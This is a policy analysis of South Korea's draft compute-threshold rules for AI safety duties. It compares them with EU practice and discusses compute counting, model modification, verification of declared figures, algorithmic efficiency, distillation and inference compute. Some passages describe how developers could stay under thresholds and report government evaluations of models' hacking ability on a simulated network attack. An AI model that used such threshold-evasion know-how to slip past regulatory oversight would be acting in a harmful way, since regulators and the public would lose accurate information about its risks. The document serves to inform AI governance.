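| Filtering and preparing data | Not listed; counts if it contributes to capabilities | Counts, unless its contribution was not substantial |
| Generating synthetic data for private use | Counts, including discarded output | Probably counts |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Excluded | Unclear |
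| Failed experiments | Excluded if they only taught staff something | Probably excluded, but arguable |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| Training the models that went into a merged model | Counts | Probably counts |
| Training a larger model whose answers a smaller one learns from | Excluded | Unclear |

**Synthetic data** is training data that an AI model has produced. Generating it requires only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × N operations per token. If a trillion-parameter model writes ten trillion tokens, that takes 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the developer then trains a trillion-parameter model on the best tenth of those tokens, which takes another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission counts the generation of all ten trillion tokens, because the developer could not have selected the best ones without producing the rest. If the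 model being trained had already used 8 × 10^25 FLOP, its total would be 1.06 × 10^26 with the generation and 8.6 × 10^25 without it.

The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text. A developer could therefore lower its count by publishing its own synthetic data, but having to share the data with competitors will usually deter it.

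Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate most synthetic data, reasoning that a developer can reuse the data for other models, just as it can reuse human writing. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation as part of training compute. They would, however, count the compute used to generate data that depends on the current state of the model being trained. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that ignored data generation altogether would leave out more than 99 per cent of that computation.

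**Failed runs** are mostly outside the EU count. The Commission excludes experiments that improve a model only through the lessons people learn from them. The Korean exclusion does not make this distinction. An experiment that led staff to a much better training recipe arguably contributed substantially to the final model, so under a strict reading, the Korean draft could count more compute than the EU does. The difference could be large, given how much compute the biggest companies use for experiments. If a run crashes and the developer resumes from a saved copy, the work before that copy counts because it shaped the final parameters, but the work between the copy and the crash is lost.

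**Merged models** combine the parameters of two or more models, often by averaging them. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train one copy further on medicine and the same amount to train another on law. Each copy has a total of 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, below the Korean cutoff. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add the extra training of both copies, which gives the merged model 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and puts it above the cutoff. They concede that this total overstates the merged model's ability, because merging generally improves performance by less than the added compute would suggest.

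Erben and colleagues propose a different rule for a developer that uses ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, as the experts in one larger model. They would count only the largest, which gives 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's rule counts the compute used to produce all the parameters that the developer builds in, which gives 10^26. The same model would thus either reach the Korean cutoff or be at a tenth of it, and the Korean draft, at least in the clauses BSA quotes, doesn't specify which rule applies. As Erben and colleagues recognise, counting only the largest model could also let a developer hide compute by assembling a model from many slightly smaller ones.

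The ministry could replace "substantial contribution" with a test that doesn't require anyone to measure improvement. Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. This test would settle most of these cases quickly. It would also exclude the web-page filter, so the ministry would have to stop counting pre-processing.

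They also propose letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. This would work badly near a cutoff, because a model that used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could appear to have used only about 8.8 × 10^25.

### When another company modifies the model

Many companies build on a model that someone else trained. Article 3(1)2 of the draft Notice places all the safety duties on an operator that makes a "substantial modification" to a model and thereby brings it under Article 32. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and another company fine-tunes it with 1.1 × 10^25. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, so the modified model meets the compute condition. If it also meets the technology and risk conditions, and the modification counts as substantial, the second company must manage the risks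 of the whole model. The original developer, which used 89 per cent of the training compute, has no duties under Article 32.

In the EU, by contrast, the second company would not become a provider. The Commission regards a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, and here it used about 12 per cent. The original developer would already have the EU's systemic-risk duties, because its model was trained with well over 10^25 FLOP.

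The Korean result depends on how close the base model is to the cutoff, while the EU result depends on the relative size of the modification. The table assumes that the models meet the other two Korean conditions and that the ministry considers each modification substantial.

| Base model | Modification | Total | Who has the Korean duties | Does the modifier become an EU provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
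| 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^26 | The modifier | No (12 per cent) |
| 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | Nobody | Yes (40 per cent) |
| 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 | Apparently only the original developer | Yes (40 per cent) |

The last row shows the strangest result. As BSA describes the draft, someone who modifies a model takes on the duties only if the change brings the model under Article 32 for the first time. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to change a model already above the cutoff would have no duties, while one that uses a seventh as much to bring a smaller model under Article 32 would have all of them.

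In the EU, if the modifier doesn't know the base model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the one-third test with a fixed threshold. For a base model with systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The modification in the example is more than three times as large, so the modifier would become a provider with systemic-risk duties only because the original developer had kept its figures secret. In South Korea, a modifier without the base figure couldn't work out the total.

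BSA's main objection is that the Korean rule puts the whole burden on the company that modifies a model, which knows the least about it. Article 32 requires an operator to assess risks across the AI's entire life cycle, including training stages the modifier took no part in. Fine-tuning a model doesn't give a company access to the original training data, test results or known weaknesses. BSA wants the modifier to be responsible only for risks from its own changes.

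BSA overstates the risk that routine fine-tuning could trigger the duties. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, around 1 per cent of the main training run. A modification of that size would cross the Korean cutoff only if the base model had already used at least 9.965 × 10^25 FLOP. The modification in the example is about thirty times larger than Meta's and would cost nearly $8 million at the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler estimated. But large modifications may become more common. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about a fifth of its R1 model's compute for post-training.

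The objection about missing information is better, but BSA's remedy would leave a gap. If the modifier were responsible only for its own changes and the original developer had no duties, nobody would have to assess the finished model. Some risks come from the combination of the base model and the changes. For instance, a base model might know a great deal about software flaws but plan poorly, and fine-tuning might improve its planning enough for it to carry out an attack. Neither company would find that risk by looking only at its own work. The modifier can find it by testing the finished model, which doesn't require the original training data.

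A fairer rule would require the modifier to test the whole model but not to document training decisions it didn't make. The original developer would have to give the modifier its test results and a list of known weaknesses. The EU already requires most providers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build products on them. A Korean version would need to cover developers of models trained with somewhat less than 10^26 FLOP, because a modification can take those models over the cutoff.

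The ministry would also have to decide how to treat successive modifications. If one company adds 6 × 10^24 FLOP to the 9 × 10^25 FLOP model and a second company then adds the same amount, the second has all the duties and the first has none, because the total is 9.6 × 10^25 after the first modification and 1.02 × 10^26 after the second.

### Checking a declared figure

Regulators mostly have to rely on the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the UK and the United States have all done so, and that none has an independent technical means of checking the figures. If the Korean ministry suspected that a reported figure was false, it would need something to compare that figure with.

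The easiest check is to ask the developer for both estimates and the numbers behind them. To keep the estimates consistent, a developer that understated its training tokens would also have to understate its number of chips, its training hours or the share of top speed the chips achieved. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of a violation. Since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, the check would catch a large understatement but would miss one that lowered a model's reported compute from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the cutoff.

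The two estimates can also agree without confirming each other. Developers often calculate the share of top speed from the number of tokens the model processes per second, using the same six operations per parameter. Multiplying that share by the number of chips, their top speed and the training time gives 6 × N × D again, so an error in the token count would appear in both estimates and the comparison would not reveal it. For an independent check, the regulator needs the share of top speed from the chips' own activity records.

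Electricity use provides a separate check. If 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, the 145-day run on 20,000 chips would use about 70 gigawatt-hours. A company that claimed to have done half as much training on the same chips would have to explain where the rest of the electricity went. It might have a good explanation, since meter readings don't show whether the chips were training a model, answering users' requests or doing scientific computing.

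Cloud companies' billing records are more useful, and regulators could use them now. Software can also tell from patterns in power use and network traffic whether a customer is training AI. It was right 95 per cent of the time in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. A developer could also split its training between several cloud companies. Many of the records that a regulator in Seoul or Brussels would need are in other countries, and it would need companies or governments there to cooperate.

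A meter inside the chip would be harder to avoid. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and the chip's owner may be able to tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

Regulators can also look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute, and protect employees who report false figures. High test scores can justify an inquiry but can't prove that the declared figure is false, because the developer may have found a better training method. An employee may be the only practical source of evidence about an undeclared training run.

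With these tools, the Korean ministry could probably confirm that a model declared at 10^25 FLOP was below the cutoff, because hiding a tenfold difference would require false records of chips, electricity and data. It would need access to the developer's logs to confirm this for a model declared at 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

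## Where training compute misjudges risk

A compute cutoff can misclassify a model's risk even when training compute is counted exactly. South Korea's Article 32 doesn't cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, while the developer of a harmless model above that cutoff may do months of safety work that protects no one. There are clear examples of the first error in 2026, and the decree's other two conditions can't correct it.

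### Less compute for the same ability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through cleaner training text, better model designs and better training methods. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from data. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a developer could match a model trained at the Korean cutoff of 10^26 FLOP with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year later. After two years, it would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a ninth of the cutoff.

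The compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given level of performance is usually estimated to fall threefold a year. The estimate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that this compute halved every 8.4 months. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold. The compute needed for image-recognition models fell at about the same pace, halving every nine months.

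Most newer estimates are higher. Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, reviews them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, which campaigns for strict limits on AI development, estimates 16-fold or 60-fold using models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the method of averaging. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a lower estimate of 1.6-fold for better algorithms alone, with the training data and model size held fixed.

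| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | What 10^26 FLOP becomes after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | Better algorithms only | 1.6-fold | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| The 2024 study | First large run, 2012 to 2023 | About 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly the first large run | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Ho's best guess | All training | 10-fold | 10^24 |
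| MIRI, median | Followers catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Followers catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 |

MIRI's figures measure how fast other developers catch up with an existing ability, including by copying methods and learning from rivals' models. This is probably the most relevant rate for setting a threshold, because the ministry needs to know how long models with a dangerous ability will still need more training compute than the threshold.

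The high estimates rest on very few models. One method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* groups models by ability and, within each group, fits a line to those that used less compute than any before them. Three such models are enough. If they used 10^25, 2 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP at yearly intervals, the line falls fivefold a year. But one unusual pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. Ho points out that a fivefold fall every month would be 5^12 a year, or about 244 million-fold.

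Participants in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* debated whether Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, which used a lot of compute for their capabilities, had inflated MIRI's figure. One replied that in groups without either model, the compute needed for a given capability still fell 16- to 26-fold a year. A critic thought even those rates were slightly high, but also thought threefold a year was too low.

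The 2024 study left out post-training and assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. According to Ho, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Nearly all the estimates may overstate progress on real work because they rely on standard tests, which developers can train for.

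Past falls in the compute needed for a given performance may be a poor guide to future ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without individual improvements. These experiments and a survey of other research accounted for an efficiency gain of less than 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study implied a gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Much of the difference seems to depend on scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16.

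Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the total gain in training efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Every serious developer has already made both changes, so they can't lower the compute needed for a given ability again. But Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments above 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated the trend to 10^23. Ho also notes that models improved over the past year with little growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

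*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An H100, a data-centre chip, could perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at full speed. If the compute needed to train a given ability is 10^26 FLOP today and falls threefold each year, a year on one H100 would be enough after about seven years, or after about three and a half if it falls tenfold each year.

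### Learning from other models and from practice

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Ordinary text shows only which word came next, such as "rain" after "heavy". The teacher can supply scores for several possible next words, perhaps 0.6 for "rain", 0.2 for "snow" and 0.1 for "traffic", so the student learns more from each example. A student trained only on the teacher's written answers still gets clean worked solutions instead of web text of mixed quality.

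DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the compute. At that ratio, a student model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could nearly match a model at the Korean cutoff. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so the ratio may be quite different for a large model.

In distillation, a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs normally can't surpass the teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a company with little compute to keep up: improving its own methods faster than richer rivals, copying their methods, and training on their models' outputs. Only the first could put it ahead. Distillation therefore spreads dangerous abilities more than it creates them, and someone usually has to train a large model first. The large model's developer may have assessed its risks under Article 32, but the developer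 of a student model below the cutoff has no such duty and can leave out the teacher's safeguards.

Reinforcement learning adds ability through practice. The model attempts a task such as a programming problem many times, software checks the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Ho's review credits early reasoning models, which learned to work through problems step by step, with a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on science and mathematics tests. Part of that gain depends on giving the model longer to reason when people use it.

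Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that post-training methods could improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. The fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent of the compute used in the initial training run, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. If a developer used 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the initial run and 2 × 10^23 for post-training, the model's counted compute would be 2.02 × 10^25 FLOP, but it might perform like one trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

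Heim and Koessler recommended leaving post-training out of the compute count because it used so little. That advice soon became outdated, as about a fifth of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 went to post-training. Erben and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. They attributed this partly to synthetic data and self-play, in which a model generates its own training material.

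*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, partly through reinforcement learning. The company then distilled them into a single model, which generated its own answers and learned from how the specialists would have scored each token.

A developer could also deliberately use such techniques to stay under a threshold. *Beyond Training* lists several from earlier research, including reusing parts of existing models and expanding a small trained model into a larger one. These work only if the rule lets the developer exclude earlier training from its total, so a properly cumulative count would stop most of them. It would not stop a developer from staying under the threshold by using better data or a better training recipe.

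### Specialised models

A model can be dangerous without having broad ability. Small models trained on DNA or protein sequences can help researchers design biological molecules, and someone might use one to make a virus more harmful. The US order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for such models. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a run of that size costs about $70,000, which a university department could afford.

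The US set its figure as a precaution, so it isn't evidence that any model of that size had caused harm. A harmful design also does nothing until someone with the right skills and equipment makes it in a laboratory. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and expect other regulation to deal with part of the problem. In South Korea, the rules on high-impact AI are the obvious candidate, but a research tool for designing proteins doesn't clearly belong to any of the ten areas of use they list, so such a model could fall outside both these rules and the Act's compute-based rules.

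### Strong models far below the Korean cutoff

CCIA complained that the Korean rule would miss DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024 that anyone could download and run. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek then trained it further to make R1, a reasoning model, which brought the total to only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes R1's results on popular tests as close to those of the leading models of the time.

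That was nearly two years ago, and the open-weight models of 2026 are much stronger. *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) give the figures for a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, which trained it in two large stages. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a Korean model from SK Telecom. The same formula gives these totals:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of the Korean cutoff |
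|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 32 billion | About 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 9.7% |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7% |

The DeepSeek figures leave out post-training, which could put V4-Pro over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That would take another 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the specialist models may well have used that much. V4-Pro would still need ten times its compute to reach South Korea's 10^26 cutoff.

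DeepSeek's own tests put V4-Pro's reasoning slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and slightly behind GPT-5.4, and the company concludes that V4-Pro trails the best models by three to six months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a wider range of abilities and estimated the gap at about eight months. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to report a small gap, and CAISI works for a government that competes with China. Even if the gap is eight months, V4-Pro is about as capable as the frontier models of mid-2025. If those models needed a safety assessment, so does V4-Pro, but Article 32 doesn't require one.

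Efficiency has kept improving since. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports that the model uses 8 or 16 billion parameters per token, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro, and that its base version performs about as well in DeepSeek's internal tests. If DeepSeek trained it on the same 33 trillion tokens as V4-Pro, the training took at most about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of V4-Pro's total. DeepSeek partly credits better selection of training data. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on fewer tokens than its predecessor, yet A.X K2 scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some tests.

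The hardest case for the Korean cutoff is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports a text ranking in which K3 finished above the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Kimi K3*, the developer's summary, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion per token. To reach 10^26 FLOP, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. With 33 trillion tokens, training K3 would have taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. K3 therefore probably matched some of the best models in the world on general tests with training compute well below the Korean cutoff.

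### Harmless models above the line

Nobody has shown that a model above 10^26 FLOP is harmless. Epoch AI places only three models above that cutoff, all of them general-purpose, so the large but harmless model that critics worry about is still hypothetical.

Grok-3 is the best candidate for a model that the compute threshold now covers unnecessarily. When xAI released it in February 2025, it was among the most capable models, so examining it made sense. By April 2026, anyone could download V4-Pro, which was trained with about 1/47 as much compute and is almost certainly more capable. A criminal now has little reason to prefer Grok-3, even though it is no safer than it was at release. The Korean technology condition should exclude a model like this if the ministry accepts that a model can stop being "most advanced".

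The cost of a needless assessment is uncertain because no developer has yet had to go through one under Article 32, but the computing for tests is cheap. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost of one full attempt by Opus 4.6 as roughly $85. Ten attempts would cost $850, or about 0.001% of the cost of a $70 million training run.

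Most of the expense would be staff, since the guidelines call for independent assessors, quarterly updates and an incident team. If this took ten specialists at $300,000 a year each, it would cost $3 million a year, or about 4 per cent of the cost of the chips for the training run. A large AI company could easily afford that, but a public research body might have to cancel other work. The harm from missing a dangerous model has no such limit, so a regulator should accept several unnecessary assessments to avoid missing one.

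### Hooker's critique and the reply

Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the language model developer Cohere, set out the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers, draws on the essay to argue that compute alone doesn't determine how capable a model is, because data quality, post-training and design also matter. It adds that a model's risk depends not only on its capability but also on what its training data contained, where people use it and what safeguards it has.

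The primer contrasts compute thresholds with older ones, such as those for low birth weight or for obstacles near airports, where it argues that researchers have established a clear, direct link between the measurement and the harm. It also predicts that developers will game a compute threshold rather than reduce risk, and that safety staff will spend time on large models instead of more immediate problems.

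Some of Cohere's evidence is weaker than it looks. Its primer notes that Falcon 180B performs worse than Llama 3 8B despite having more than twenty times as many parameters, but this compares size, not training compute. The primer also states that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds then in place. That was right for 10^26 FLOP, but by later estimates four models had already passed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2023. Cohere's own models are among the small ones it praises, although a high threshold would also have exempted the company and burdened its larger rivals.

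Cohere's main prediction was that more and more models far below the threshold would outperform models above it while facing less oversight. This has held up well, and V4-Pro and Grok-3 are a clear example.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises real difficulties but misjudges the purpose of thresholds, which they want only as a first filter. They also expect better methods to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, giving regulators time to react. Another argument for thresholds, made in Transformer, is that new dangers will probably appear first in the models with the most compute. *Beyond Training* agrees with Hooker that training compute no longer determines ability at the frontier, but still calls a threshold useful as a first screen.

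### Did the new dangers of 2026 appear above the line first?

In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023, in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both are closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, and both come from companies with enormous computing resources, which fits the reply to Hooker.

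The 2026 evidence doesn't show that 10^26 FLOP is the right threshold, because outsiders don't know how much compute either model took. The largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, but xAI did not produce the jump, so a regulator that looked only at the model with the most known compute would have examined the wrong company. The evidence therefore supports a looser version of the reply, in which new dangers appear first at the few developers with the most resources, but not necessarily in the largest training run.

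The reply also depends on how long smaller or cheaper models take to catch up. AISI measured this for hacking by giving open-weight models the same tests as earlier closed models. The first test had 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts, and models had five attempts at each. The second was the simulated network attack, called The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

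| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | The Last Ones | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

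AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The estimate probably underrates the open models slightly, because the testers didn't try especially hard to get the best out of them. The network attack is also weaker evidence of hacking skill than the short tasks, since a model may stall there only because it plans badly over long stretches.

A lag of a few months now makes a large difference in what a model can do. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking tasks the best models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

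Open models had only partly caught up with the April jump by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether K3 could turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models achieved it for 20 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

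K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected network would be harder to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this. Anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards anyway, and nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

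K3's results also show that general tests can mislead about a particular danger. K3 was close to the frontier in general rankings but far behind in writing attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain the difference. If K3 learned partly from closed models, it would have had fewer examples of hacking to learn from, because those models' safeguards block many requests for help with it.

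Cheap models also make a dangerous ability available to more people. AISI estimates that a full attempt at the network attack costs $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with the closed models. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, though V4-Pro doesn't get nearly as far.

For South Korea, the delay limits how much warning the threshold can give. Suppose a developer determines on the day of release that its model is covered, and takes the full three months allowed to submit its results. If an open model of similar ability follows four to seven months after release, the ministry has one to four months to warn hospitals, banks and other likely targets.

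## Compute used to run models

South Korea's cutoff of 10^26 FLOP counts only the computation used to train a model. A model trained with slightly less can then use any amount of operating compute, the computation spent on answering requests, without reaching the cutoff. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* surveyed compute thresholds in the EU, the United States and the UK and found none that attaches a duty to operating compute. The survey's table leaves out South Korea and California, but California's threshold also counts only training compute.

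The EU comes closest to an exception. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that providers can follow to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, lists operating compute among the possible triggers for a light round of tests. Providers that sign the code must also update their risk report if extra operating compute materially changes what a model can do and so undermines their case that its risks are acceptable. Both provisions apply only to models the Act already treats as posing systemic risk, so more operating compute can't bring a new model under the systemic-risk duties.

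Erben and colleagues leave the compute used to run models out of their proposed threshold because they expect other companies to add these techniques after the developer has finished its work. This argument is less convincing for the largest developers, which train their models to reason at length and run the service themselves.

### How more computation improves an answer

A trained model can do better on a task, with no change to its parameters, if it gets more computation to work with. There are three common ways to provide it:

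- **Longer reasoning.** The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Every token takes another pass through the model, so ten times as many tokens takes roughly ten times the compute.
- **Many attempts.** Software gives the model the same problem many times and keeps the best result. This works well when results are easy to check, as with a program that either runs or crashes.
- **Teams of agents.** Software divides a job among several copies of the model, which search for information, write code and check each other's work. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a conference presentation, notes that one such job can involve hundreds of calls to the model.

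The Go program AlphaGo Zero gives an unusually clean measurement of the effect of using more compute to run a model, because its parameters were the same with and without search. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reports that the trained program had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional, when it chose each move without looking ahead, and 5,185, far above any human, when it searched through possible continuations first. On the Elo scale that Go ratings use, a gap of 2,130 points means the weaker player should win about one game in 200,000.

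Repeated attempts can also help an attacker. In the July 2026 tests, Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack once in ten tries. If its true success rate is 10 per cent and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65 per cent in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10) and 96 per cent in thirty. One success is too little evidence to estimate the rate precisely, and on a real network the first failed attempt might alert the defenders.

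Researchers have estimated how much training compute can be replaced by extra compute per answer. Ord estimates that using ten times the compute per answer helps about as much as using 3 to 10 times the training compute, though gains often level off after a few such increases. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can replace about 100 times the training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the Korean cutoff, could perform like one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and coding, they think 100,000 to a million times the compute per answer can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute.

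These estimates are based largely on research from 2023 and 2024, and developers have been raising the point at which gains level off. Ord cites a December 2024 demonstration in which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so some of the improvement must have come from training.

Extra computation helps most with tasks that have checkable answers and take people a long time. Hacking fits that description, since it is usually clear whether an attack has worked. Designing a dangerous virus probably fits it less well, because nobody can check the design without laboratory work.

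Training compute still matters, because a model trained with more of it can also benefit from extra operating compute. A small model given a lot of operating compute may match a large model in ordinary use, but matching it is harder when the large model gets the same amount. Ord therefore expects the most capable models to remain those that rely on large amounts of compute, and doesn't conclude that governments should abandon training thresholds.

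### Three quantities a rule could use

A law based on the compute used to run models would have to specify what to measure. The examples in the table use a model with 10^12 active parameters (the parameters it uses for each token). Running the model takes about two operations per active parameter, or 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token.

| Quantity | Unit | Example | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per answer | FLOP | 2 × 10^16 for 10,000 tokens | Ability on a particular task |
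| Total compute of a service | FLOP over a period | 10^26 in 50 days at a trillion tokens a day | Scale of use |
| Speed of a data centre | FLOP/s | 10^20 for about 100,000 H100 chips | Capacity |

### Compute per answer

An answer of 10,000 tokens, including any reasoning hidden from the user, takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP at 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. That costs about 1.4 cents at the 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP. Using a thousand times as much computation on one question would cost about $14. Real costs are higher because chips usually run further below their top speed when answering requests than when training.

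Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many developers would get around a threshold by using more compute to run their models, because every request would become more expensive. This is a good argument about mass-market services. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day could produce 100 million answers of 10,000 tokens each, which would cost $1.4 billion a day at $14 per answer. But an attacker with a single target can easily afford $14, so the argument is poor in that case. Ord makes a similar point about people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, who need high performance on only a few tasks.

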